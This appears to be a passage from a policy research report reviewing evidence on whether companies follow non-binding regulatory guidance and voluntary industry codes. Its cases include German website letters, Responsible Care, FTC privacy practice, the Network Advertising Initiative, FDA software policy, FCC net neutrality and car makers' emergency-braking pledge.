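The results from before the reminder are the best guide to what made a message effective, because some owners later received the wrong wording by mistake.

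| Message | Owners who fixed the fault before the reminder |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 7% |
| By email | 34% |
| By letter | 44% |
| From the computer science group | 39% |
| From a private citizen | 40% |
| From the law group | 45% |
| Describing a risk to privacy | 30% |
| Describing a breach of the law | 43% |
| Describing a breach and a possible fine | 50% |

The wording mattered most. Owners who read only about the risk to privacy were 23 points more likely to act than the control group. Mentioning the law added 13 points, and mentioning fines added almost 7 more. So the privacy message, which didn't mention the law, had more than half the effect of the strongest wording, although some owners may have guessed that the fault was illegal.

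Ignorance explains much of this. Only 13% of the owners who answered the question in a later survey had known that the setting was off, and about a fifth had not known that their site used Google Analytics. Many evidently had little use for the service, since 36% of those who fixed the fault removed it altogether. For owners who had not known, a message supplied the missing information, which is one way guidance can work without a threat.

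Owners trusted the private citizen least but acted on that message about as often as on the computer scientists' message. Maass and colleagues suggest that some may also have acted because they feared legal action would follow, though they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because German competitors can demand payment when they send a formal warning about a breach. Earlier experiments had found little difference between senders. *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, a report on a similar experiment with 581 hacked German sites, calls the evidence on senders and wording inconsistent.

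Because of the mistake with the reminders, everyone due a reminder letter from the law group received the version that mentioned fines, whatever their first letter had said. After the reminder, 45% of owners who had read about fines in both letters fixed the fault, compared with about 30% of those whose first letter had been milder. Some of the latter may have recognised the letterhead and assumed that the second letter repeated the first. If firms treat regulators the same way, a gentle first approach could weaken a later warning, but this comparison arose by accident in one experiment.

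These letters resemble early guidance in that the senders could not punish anyone and owners were free to ignore them. They differ in that each letter concerned an existing duty and told a particular owner about a particular fault. The repair cost almost nothing, and owners could confirm that it had worked. A regulator might expect similar results from writing to an app developer about a setting that exposes children's data. It should expect much less from a report asking an entire industry for "reasonable" security, because few firms will see that it applies to them. We also can't infer much from small German website owners about a large company that knows exactly what data it sells and earns a lot from it.

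### Chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care

No comparable experiment has tested a whole industry code on technology firms, but researchers have used comparison groups to study codes for factories. King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, with other chemical companies. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including nearly three years before the code began. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

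They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Without this step, companies with large plants, or in naturally dirty parts of the industry, would have looked badly managed.

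Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the trade association, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce. But large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The mix of members did not noticeably change after 1990, so heavy polluters did not join in large numbers after that. All members had to adopt the code, and some no doubt belonged for reasons unrelated to it.

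Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect in either direction. The results give no sign that the code helped its members, but they are weaker evidence that it made them worse.

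Compared with the years before 1990, members reduced their emissions no faster after the code began, while the rest of the industry reduced theirs faster than before. One explanation is that the code drew critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members misses a benefit of the code, because the code also affected non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

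King and Lenox suspected that the code failed because nobody outside the industry checked compliance or punished violations. They contrasted it with a programme for nuclear power stations, whose industry body could turn to the government's nuclear regulator. The industry body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. The chemical industry later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King wrote in an article for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report had credited their research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

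The finding about who joins probably applies to technology codes too, so anyone judging a code by its members' conduct needs to know how they behaved before joining. The study would be difficult to repeat with technology companies, however, because they often publish figures only when they join a scheme, which leaves no figures from non-members for comparison. Chemical plants above a certain size had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Technology firms can also change faster than factories, which may need new equipment to reduce pollution. A web publisher can start honouring an opt-out on dozens of sites at once and stop just as quickly.

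### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations, report them and correct them.

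Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing willingness to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

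The result about explicit threats complicates the threat model, which mainly explains why firms agree to a code. A threat may persuade a reluctant firm to sign without making it more willing to do what the code requires. Regulators may also threaten the firms they trust least, in which case the threat would indicate weak commitment rather than cause it.

Technology regulators can use the finding about poor records directly, since the FTC knows which companies have broken earlier settlements and could check those companies' promises first. The finding about close supervision is harder to apply to early guidance. Inspectors could visit a factory and compare its emissions with existing legal limits, but a new technology may have no such limits, and the regulator may have no right to inspect.

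## What officials and company staff say in interviews

Officials and company staff both say that frequent inspections give firms a reason to follow guidance as well as to keep promises. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people about guidance that firms may legally ignore. About a quarter were career officials, almost half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials. The interviewees' experience covered eight areas of regulation, including medicines, the environment, banking, aviation and workplace safety.

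Parrillo started with people connected to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which had commissioned the study, and asked each for further names. This method is good for finding people who know how guidance works, but it does not produce a representative sample. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why firms follow guidance than of how often they do.

### Four pressures

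Companies that need prior approval can find guidance almost impossible to ignore. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, and a company may spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on studies before it applies. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that applicants should find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". Another former official said that when a company asks to design a study differently from the guidance, staff often reply that it may, but that they will judge the choice during the review, which comes after the company has paid for the study.

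This pressure is stronger the more a refusal or delay would hurt the company. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies its emissions, so even a year's delay could put it behind a competitor. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its permit can keep operating under the old one, so it is freer to argue. Pesticide makers do nearly everything the agency asks before it registers a product, and much less afterwards.

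Companies have an interest in describing regulators as coercive, but staff at Public Citizen, a consumer group that often finds the FDA too lenient, agreed that the agency had great influence before approval. They said that compliance became a serious problem afterwards.

Continuous monitoring also makes firms follow guidance. American banks commonly undergo a multiweek examination by some agency about once a year, and the largest have examiners on site all year. Banking rules are so complicated that every bank will break some, so banks want examiners to believe their mistakes are honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "only guidance". One interviewee, who had worked in consumer finance, thought a bank would give up a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid annoying its regulator, but might fight for one worth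 $100 million.

Some firms may overestimate the risk of annoying an agency. Several people who dealt with the FDA thought its reviewers based their decisions on the data and rarely punished a company for an unrelated dispute. But a company that fears retaliation will follow the guidance even if the fear is unjustified.

Compliance staff also push their firms to follow guidance. Drug and device companies have regulatory affairs departments, whose main asset is a good relationship with the FDA. Coleen Klasmeier, a lawyer who had worked at the agency, said that these employees regard a disagreement with it as a failure and treat guidance as law, even when the company's lawyers tell them otherwise. Bank compliance officers, many of whom are not lawyers, likewise tend to ask what they must do and care little whether the answer comes from a rule or a bulletin. Small firms can pick up the same habits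 from contractors. Many doctors' practices, for example, pay specialist companies to handle their Medicare bills, and these companies learn and follow the official guidance.

The remaining pressure is the likelihood and cost of enforcement, which Parrillo divides into four parts. In simplified form, a firm has a reason to follow guidance if

*g* < *d* × (*k* + *v* × *s*)

where

- *g* is what the firm would gain by ignoring the guidance,
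- *d* is the probability that the agency notices and opens a case,
- *k* is what the case would cost the firm even if it won,
- *v* is the probability that the agency proves a violation, and
- *s* is the cost of the penalty.

An executive at a drug manufacturer described making roughly this calculation. Bad publicity can be the largest cost, but only for some offences. Parrillo cites share-price research that found accounting fraud cost companies about seven times the expected penalties and damages, because investors stopped trusting them. Pollution cases cost companies little beyond the penalties and damages, perhaps because the victims were not their customers.

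Firms sometimes follow guidance willingly. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), given to a House committee, says most firms probably want guidance most of the time. A lawyer for home appliance makers told Parrillo they would be "cast adrift" without it.

### Structure and intent

Critics often accuse agencies of using guidance to impose rules without the public comment that a rule requires. In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony argued that agencies often meant to coerce firms while pretending that the guidance was optional. Parrillo agrees that many firms have no practical choice, but thinks that officials' intentions have little to do with it. A bank, for example, would follow its examiner's bulletin whether or not the agency meant to coerce it. He points instead to Congress, which decides which products need approval and which firms an agency examines,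 and to the federal sentencing guidelines and prosecutors that encouraged companies to build compliance departments.

Some agencies relieve the pressure by granting exceptions. Others refuse because an exception for one company brings complaints from its competitors and requests from everyone else, and officials need time to consider each request. Parrillo also finds some officials who refuse simply because they are sure the guidance is right. He considers this the most troubling case, because a policy that an agency will not reconsider should go through the procedure for making rules.

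If Parrillo is right, the wording of guidance matters less than people on either side of this dispute suppose. A regulator with no power over approvals, no inspectors and few enforcement lawyers would gain little from firmer wording, while a bank regulator would still influence banks even if it labelled every page "non-binding".

### A website and a device maker

If the FDA and the FTC had each advised companies in 2005 to encrypt the personal data they held, a medical device maker and a shopping website would have received much the same document under very different conditions.

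| Pressure | Device maker | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Needs the FDA's permission to sell a new device | Needs no permission |
| Continuous monitoring | Inspections and repeated applications | None, unless it is already under an FTC order |
| Compliance staff | A regulatory affairs department | Perhaps a privacy officer |
| Enforcement | Can damage sales and future dealings with the FDA | Rare, and usually without a fine for a first deceptive statement |

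Suppose, with invented numbers, that encryption costs each company $2 million. The device maker expects to earn $4 million a month from a new product and thinks ignoring the advice carries a 20% risk of delaying approval by six months. The expected loss is $4.8 million, so it encrypts the data. The website's owner thinks there is a 1% chance of an FTC case, which would cost $1 million to defend. The FTC would have a 50% chance of winning and imposing an order that costs another $1 million to obey. The owner's expected loss is only $15,000, so it will ignore the advice unless it has another reason to encrypt.

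Few websites employed anyone to argue for the FTC's view. Kayworth, Brocato and Whitten (2005) still described the chief privacy officer as an "emerging corporate position" in *What is a Chief Privacy Officer?* The pressure of prior approval on the device maker can also disappear if the FDA decides not to review a product, as it later did with some health software.

The FTC was not one of Parrillo's eight main areas, but the few interviewees who discussed it support this comparison. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, thought its guidance did little to change companies' behavior. The FTC sued about 25 firms that ran debt-settlement scams, and had to prove each time that the conduct was illegal. Most scams continued until the FTC made a binding rule, which allowed much quicker cases. Against reputable companies, Vladeck said, the FTC could usually win only if a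 company had fallen below a standard its industry already accepted, so guidance alone could not raise that standard.

Vladeck named an exception, the FTC's 2009 guidance on product endorsements, which he credited with restoring an old norm that social media had disrupted. He also thought many small app makers were willing to obey the law but did not know what it required, and that the FTC should focus on informing them. His view of small app makers fits the German experiment in which letters prompted website owners to fix a fault that most had not known about.

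Mortgage companies offer a closer comparison because two agencies gave them guidance. A former official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Parrillo that these companies followed the bureau's guidance more than the FTC's. The bureau could examine the companies and had whole units working on the industry, while the FTC assigned only a few lawyers to it. This is one person's impression, and it favors the official's former employer, but it fits what Parrillo's account predicts.

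### What leading privacy officers said

Privacy officers gave the FTC much more credit. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) draws on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field. The officers worked at nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*.

Privacy officers said that the law's vagueness had made their companies do more about privacy. In a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2010), Bamberger and Mulligan call the FTC a "roving regulator" with broad but ambiguous powers. It could object to a practice as unfair even if no statute mentioned it, and its workshops and investigations kept changing what companies expected it to object to. Privacy officers therefore had to ask what customers would expect and what the FTC might dislike in a year's time, rather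 than check a new product against a list. This gave them a reason to join the discussion while engineers could still change the design. Some officers owed their jobs to FTC cases against their employers.

Bamberger and Mulligan worry that a law built around notice and consent would weaken this position. Companies might go back to treating privacy as a legal check at the end of a project, and would have less need for a senior employee to interpret what the public and the regulator wanted.

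Vagueness alone cannot explain why companies did more, and it probably had that effect only once they had something to fear. In 1994, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that seven American companies largely neglected privacy, and argued that this was partly because the law was unclear. By 2010 the United States still had no general privacy law, but the FTC had begun to bring cases, states had required companies to tell people when their data leaked, and journalists and campaigners were paying attention. The privacy officers mentioned all of these changes.

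Evidence from Europe also makes it harder to credit legal vagueness for strong privacy practices. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, extended the research to Germany, Spain and France, and later added Britain. They told Solove in an interview about their 2015 book that leading firms in Germany and the United States had the strongest practices, while those in the other three countries lagged behind. German firms evidently took privacy seriously without America's legal uncertainty, since Germany had a comprehensive data protection law. Germany also shared a European framework with the countries that lagged.

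Bamberger and Mulligan's best-known example of change without a new law followed a public scandal and owes little to guidance. In 2004, Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, who went to prison. Members of Congress and human rights groups condemned the company. Yahoo then gave its privacy staff more power and set up a human rights programme. Some years later, it fought in a secret court against the US National Security Agency's demands for customers' data. Bamberger and Mulligan credit the earlier changes for this resistance.

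### FTC settlements as a body of law

To reduce the uncertainty, privacy lawyers read the FTC's settlements and reports as closely as investors read the Federal Reserve chairman's statements, according to Solove and Hartzog. By 2014 courts had decided hardly any of the FTC's privacy cases, so lawyers had little else to go on. Over time the agency's demands became more specific, until some resembled rules. They also came to cover conduct other than broken promises, such as unfair default settings.

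Guidance gains some force because a recommendation in a report may later appear as a charge in a complaint. But companies that read these documents closely don't necessarily follow the recommendations. A lawyer may study a settlement to learn the least the company can do without prompting a case.

Vladeck's account also suggests that if the FTC could win only against companies that fell below an accepted industry standard, its settlements would mostly record practices that the better firms had already adopted. Solove and Hartzog similarly describe the FTC as turning existing norms and best practices into requirements. This can usefully force laggards to catch up, but it would make the FTC look more influential over the leading firms than it was.

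### Inside product teams

Because chief privacy officers do not usually design products, Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, interviewed 40 engineers, programmers and lawyers and observed some product development. The interviewees worked at large technology companies, start-ups and mobile app makers, or at law firms that drafted privacy notices for such clients.

Many engineers thought of privacy as giving users notice. Many others equated it with encryption, which keeps intruders out but doesn't limit what the company itself collects. Few could remember meeting individually with a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss a product, though some had attended short group sessions on security. Companies were producing notices and training staff while engineers designed products much as before. This is close to paper compliance, although the lawyers and engineers may have sincerely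 believed they were protecting privacy.

Waldman presents these findings as preliminary and says they describe only some designers and lawyers. Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at making privacy part of product design, a result especially relevant to guidance.

### Reconciling the accounts

The accounts differ partly because the researchers chose different subjects. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders, while Marotta-Wurgler's sample of 261 privacy policies included those of very obscure websites. Those 261 policies met 39% of the FTC's 2012 terms on average. A few companies could have improved greatly without changing that average much. If ten had raised their score from 39% to 80%, the average would have risen by less than two percentage points.

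Privacy officers also had an interest in saying that the law is vague and that companies need skilled people to interpret it, because this makes their profession look indispensable. Mulligan told privacy professionals that earlier debates about privacy law had "missed you", according to *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, published by their professional association, the IAPP. Intel and a Nokia grant helped fund the project. None of this makes the findings false, and the researchers also gained access to companies' internal processes. But a privacy officer's statement that the company goes beyond the law is weaker evidence than a product that collects less data.

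Some real improvements would not show up in a privacy policy. If a privacy officer persuades a company to drop a planned feature that would have tracked children, the policy stays the same and outside testers have nothing to find. The engineers Waldman interviewed might have known about such decisions, but few remembered even discussing privacy with a specialist. Still, a manager could have changed the plan before it reached them. Many privacy officers work through product managers and other business staff, and Waldman had not yet reported interviews with those staff, so the two studies may have missed some improvements.

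Vladeck's account suggests that a firm with no privacy officer and little to fear could ignore the FTC's reports, but a settlement can change that. According to Solove and Hartzog, a settlement may require a company to set up a privacy programme, pay for independent assessments and report on its compliance. The company then has outside monitors and employees whose job is to satisfy the regulator, as a bank does, and more reason to read the FTC's next report closely. This may be why Waldman found better practice at companies that had faced strong regulatory action, though those companies may also have been larger and better able to afford privacy staff.

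## How guidance and industry codes fared over the years

An FTC privacy settlement typically binds a company for 20 years, but members of an industry code can usually leave at any time. A code that looks strong in its first year may therefore have few members by its fifth.

### Data brokers

In late 1996, journalists and members of Congress became worried about look-up services, companies that sold personal details to anyone trying to identify or find someone. One service advertised a database covering 160 million people. Three senators asked the FTC to study the industry, and the FTC announced in March 1997 that it would. At its workshop that June, the companies said they had formed the Individual Reference Services Group (IRSG) and would write their own rules. They finished in December, the same month the FTC reported to Congress.

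The FTC's *Individual Reference Services* (1997) describes the main terms, which applied to information from non-public sources such as credit bureaus:

- Members would not give the general public Social Security numbers, dates of birth or mothers' maiden names.
- People could see the non-public information that a service held about them and opt out of its distribution to the general public.
- An outside reviewer would check each member every year and the results would be public.
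- Members that supplied data would not sell it to companies that broke the rules.

The ban on supplying rule-breakers dealt with free riding unusually well because the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and Trans Union, were among the 14 members. A small look-up service that refused the code risked losing their data. The FTC expected the code to influence almost the whole industry and recommended giving it a chance. The agency's main complaint was that people still could not check what the services had copied from public records, even though a clerk's error might lose someone a job. The companies agreed to reconsider this in 18 months.

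The Individual Reference Services Group's *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles* (1997) noted that members already followed some of the code's principles and might need up to a year to implement others. In a separate commentary, the IRSG (1997) maintained that there was no evidence of anyone using the services for unlawful purposes. Since the group saw so little wrong with its business, it presumably wrote the code mainly to satisfy the federal government.

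Outsiders learned little from the annual reviews. In *Many Failures*, a history for the campaign group World Privacy Forum, Gellman and Dixon (2011) found signs that at least some IRSG members had commissioned reviews. But they could not judge how thorough the reviewers had been, because the IRSG did not put the reports on its website.

The IRSG closed in September 2001. Its lawyer said that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy, now regulated the information. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive, because the Act covers financial institutions and look-up services are not. They cite reports from that period that members no longer felt threatened and had tired of paying for the group.

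The charge of deception is overstated. The FTC's rules under the Act also restricted how credit bureaus could use personal details from banks, and look-up services bought much of their non-public data from credit bureaus. The IRSG had sued to overturn these rules and lost in April 2001. The law therefore covered an important part of the business, although it did not replace the annual reviews or people's right to see their data. Members may have left because the threat of further legislation had faded, because a law was already in place, or for both reasons.

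### Advertising networks

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) has a longer history, and one that fits the threat model better. Its members were advertising networks, which place ads on many unrelated websites and use cookies to track people across them. The largest, DoubleClick, delivered about 1.5 billion ads a day and had profiles of about 100 million consumers, according to the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000).

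The networks announced the NAI at an FTC workshop in November 1999 and drafted its principles with the FTC's encouragement. In July 2000, the FTC called the result a "solid self-regulatory scheme" but still asked Congress for a law, which Congress never passed. In October 2001, the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said that it was too soon for general privacy legislation and that the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws.

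| Date | Pressure from Washington | NAI members bound by its rules |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | The FTC had recently asked for a law | 12 |
| Late 2001 | The FTC had stopped asking | 5 |
| 2002–2003 | Little | 2 |
| Mid-2007 | The FTC was turning back to behavioural advertising | About 10 |
| 2011 | FTC staff had backed Do Not Track | 66 |

The early counts come from the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative*. The Forum's researchers reconstructed them from archived web pages because the NAI published no list of past members. The 2007 figure is an industry expert's estimate, and the 2011 figure comes from Komanduri and colleagues, who tested the AdChoices icon.

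Fear of legislation cannot explain the whole fall from 12 members to two, because many internet companies failed or merged after the stock market crash of 2000, leaving fewer networks to join. But advertising had recovered well before 2007, when the same expert counted at least 50 companies offering behavioural targeting. Only about a fifth of them had accepted the NAI's rules, although the FTC had expected nearly the whole industry to do so.

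The rules weakened as well. From 2002 the NAI admitted associate members, which did not have to follow its principles, and by 2005 they outnumbered the full members. TRUSTe, which handled complaints for the NAI, was itself an associate member for a year. TRUSTe published less and less about those complaints and stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits the principles required.

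Dixon published these criticisms in *The Network Advertising Initiative* (2007) just as the FTC was holding a new public meeting on behavioural advertising. One was that the opt-out, which relied on a cookie, did not work consistently. ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation* reported the reply of the NAI's director, Trevor Hughes, that the tool was for opting out of one kind of marketing and was "not a one-size fits-all solution". Hughes described the tool's purpose fairly, but he did not answer the complaints about missing members and missing audits.

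The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) did respond in other ways. It dropped associate membership in 2007, and in 2008 it revised its principles and asked the public to comment on them for the first time. In an undated press release, it invited other companies to take part and promised "effective industry self-regulation". Around the time of the FTC's 2007 meeting, several companies joined or said they would.

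More members did not guarantee better conduct. In July 2011, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2011) asked the FTC to investigate eight NAI members after Stanford researchers found that they continued to track people who had opted out, contrary to the companies' own policies. Still, the revived NAI lasted, and it updated its code in 2013. The World Privacy Forum's founder called that version "remarkable", according to an online encyclopedia article, *Network Advertising Initiative*. The FTC and several states also remained interested in online tracking after 2008, so the NAI has not gone through another long period without pressure.

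Other privacy schemes from the same years followed a similar course. A group of large companies, including IBM and Ford, set up the Privacy Leadership Initiative in June 2000, announced a campaign worth $30 million to $40 million and handed over its work two years later. The Better Business Bureau's seal programme, BBBOnline, required more of its members, including independent verification and a procedure for settling complaints. It had attracted only 244 companies by 2000 and stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its stricter terms put companies off. A voluntary scheme may therefore be unable to give a regulator both high standards and wide membership.

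### How long informal pressure should last

If codes decay when regulators lose interest, a regulator has to decide how long to rely on informal pressure before making a rule. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends such pressure in industries that are changing quickly. A rule written at that stage may be based on poor information and still last for decades. If the agency does nothing, the public has no say while the industry takes shape. A threat lets the agency influence companies and change its mind later. Wu thinks informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled and officials can establish the facts.

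Wu defends only what he calls threats, such as warning letters, speeches and private meetings that give companies some notice of agency action. He excludes reports and guidelines that merely inform or recommend, so many of the FTC's staff reports would count as threats only if companies read them as a warning.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objects that regulators can also investigate. They can hold workshops, ask for public comments, or begin a rulemaking and stop if it proves unnecessary. Brito also thinks that threats give officials too much power, because officials can use them to change a company's behaviour without following the procedures that normally restrain them. This is a serious objection to secret letters and private meetings, but it is weaker against Wu's point about timing, since an investigation may take years, during which companies can carry on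 as before.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) accepts that an agency may begin with threats but wants binding rules to follow soon. Otherwise, he argues, its cautious first response becomes permanently weak regulation, and it may take a tragedy to renew the agency's interest. His two main examples are the FDA, which he thinks waited far too long, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which he thinks handled the move from threats to binding rules well.

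### Medical software at the FDA

By the mid-1980s, doctors were using a good deal of software, and some of it was dangerous. The Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation machine, killed several patients with overdoses. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) attributes the deaths to software reused from an earlier machine without proper checks.

In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy, which it revised in 1989, saying it intended to treat some medical software as a medical device even when it was sold separately from any machine. The critic Vincent Brannigan had told Congress that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan". The agency never finalized the draft but didn't withdraw it until 2005, according to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019).

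A document from before the web remained the FDA's general statement on software for 16 years. The FDA later explained that software had become so varied and complex that a single policy would be impractical. Cortez could reply that the agency must have noticed this well before 2005. But the explanation partly supports Wu, because a binding rule from 1989 would have covered the same outdated products and been harder to withdraw.

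For mobile apps, the FDA again issued guidance, first as a draft in 2011 and then in final form in 2013. It proposed to oversee apps that worked as medical devices, ignore simple ones such as calorie counters and use its discretion for many in between. In 2016, Congress removed some kinds of health software from the legal definition of a device. The following year, the FDA announced a trial in which it would assess a software company as a whole, so that trusted companies could release some products with little or no review. Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, considers this a real departure from earlier practice, but one that itself needed evaluation. The trial ended in 2022, when the FDA concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to adopt the approach.

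Medical AI now goes through procedures designed for physical devices. The FDA's annual authorisations of AI-enabled devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, and the total had passed 1,200 by 2026. Of that total, 96% took the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Kim regards the 96% as a clear sign of failure, because an AI system can differ fundamentally from the older product. But roughly 79% of all devices in Kim's own data took the same route, which makes the 96% look less striking.

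None of this proves that companies ignored the FDA's advice. The 510(k) route is a legal requirement, and companies seem to have complied with it. Cortez criticizes the FDA for putting off a difficult decision for years while the technology changed. Kim similarly concludes that decades of non-binding software guidance did little about the problem that the Therac-25 had exposed.

### Internet access at the FCC

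In a 2004 speech, FCC chairman Michael Powell asked internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including people's freedom to use the applications of their choice. The speech had no legal force. A year later, the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, which competed with its own service. The company settled and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

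The FCC adopted a policy statement based on Powell's speech in 2005. Comcast still secretly slowed its customers' file-sharing, which the Associated Press confirmed with its own tests in October 2007. The FCC ruled against Comcast in 2008, but the company had already promised to change how it managed traffic. Customer complaints and publicity may have influenced that promise as much as the policy statement did.

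Comcast went to court, and in 2010 the judges held that the FCC lacked the power to enforce its policy in this way. The FCC then adopted binding rules. Getting from a speech to a rule had taken six years, which Cortez considers far better than the FDA's record. Brito disagrees, and argues that if the FCC could hold an inquiry in 2007 and write rules in 2010, it could have started with the inquiry and never made the threat.

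An appeals court struck down the most important parts of the rules in January 2014. The FCC adopted stronger rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 under a new administration and restored them in 2024. Another appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Companies faced a binding rule in only some of these years, so making the principles binding did not make them stable.

Congress had never clearly given the FCC authority over internet access. An agency in that position cannot follow Cortez's advice simply by acting sooner. Its threats are also weaker, because a company with good lawyers may suspect they are empty. Madison River settled quickly, but Comcast could afford to fight and won.

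### The case for staying flexible

Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, is much less worried about informal methods that last. His "soft law" includes guidance, workshops, industry standards and negotiations between companies, officials and campaigners. Thierer and Brito both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, but Brito mostly attacked informal pressure, while Thierer defends a wide range of informal methods.

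Thierer argues that technology now changes too fast for traditional rules. He cites an estimate that products that once became obsolete in two years may now do so in six months. Products are also harder to classify legally, since a smartphone is a telephone, a camera, a map and a shop. He traces the preference for flexibility to the FCC, which from the late 1960s onwards chose to leave computer services largely free of telephone regulation. Officials extended this approach to the internet in the 1990s, and informal governance took the place of traditional rules.

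He calls soft law a second-best solution and says it should be judged against the real alternative, which may be no oversight at all. By that reasonable standard, the IRSG may have been worthwhile even if it lasted only four years, since Congress in 1997 had shown no sign of passing a broader law.

The success of American technology companies is weaker evidence for soft law. It suggests that light regulation did not prevent growth, which was one of the officials' hopes. But companies may have grown because they could ignore advice that would have cost them money. The NAI had two members when Google was becoming a major advertising business, and few people would credit the NAI for Google's success. Showing that flexible guidance served the public well would also require evidence that companies acted on it.

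### Automatic emergency braking

Car makers provide such evidence. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Few cars had it as standard equipment in the mid-2010s. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that only four of 684 models sold in 2014 included a complete collision avoidance system at no extra cost.

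In March 2016, 20 car makers with more than 99% of the American market publicly promised to fit automatic emergency brakes as standard on at least 95% of their cars and light trucks by the production year beginning in September 2022. Heavier pickup trucks and vans had three more years. The companies made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The brakes had to perform adequately in the institute's track tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour.

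NHTSA and the institute published each company's progress every year. In the first count, for 2017 models, four of the 20 companies had the system on more than half of their vehicles. Ten had met the target by August 2020, two years before the deadline. In December 2023, the institute announced that all 20 had met it for light vehicles.

Anyone could check this change of practice, and it happened on almost every new car. The promise had several advantages over the NAI's principles. It named a device, a percentage, a test and a date. Since virtually every competitor had signed, no company had to worry much about bearing a cost that others avoided. The brakes also helped to sell cars. And NHTSA could have written a binding rule, as consumer groups had asked two months earlier, so the companies had good reason to offer something.

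### How much would have happened anyway

Many cars would have had automatic brakes by 2023 without the pledge. The insurance institute had begun rating the systems in 2013 and soon required one for its top safety award, which companies use in their advertising. In November 2015, NHTSA announced that it would add the brakes to the technologies it recommended to car buyers. Researchers found that the systems cut crashes in which the equipped car hit the one in front by about half. In 2019, the European Union adopted a law requiring them on all new cars from July 2024, so companies that sold the same models in Europe had to install them anyway.

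It is hardest to credit the pledge for the companies that finished early, since companies such as Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had marketed their cars on safety for years. The pledge probably mattered more to the slower half, which had to equip almost all of their remaining models in the last three years. The deadline could explain that timing, but so could falling prices for cameras and radar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slower companies made half of all new cars and would have fitted the brakes to 75% of them by 2023 without the pledge. If the pledge raised this to 95%, it would add the brakes to 10% of all new cars, or 1.5 million vehicles in a year when Americans bought 15 million. That effect would be worthwhile, though much smaller than the total rise from almost nothing since 2014.

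NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a rule could, and the insurance institute calculated that this would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. These figures compare the pledge with a rule, so they do not show what companies would have done without either. They also assume that NHTSA could have issued a rule only through its usual slow procedure.

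The pledge may have delayed a rule. NHTSA rejected the consumer groups' request in January 2017, partly because the companies had already promised to act. Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule in 2021, and the agency issued one in April 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. The rule required far more than the pledge, including that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians by day and at night. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. The car makers' main trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule.

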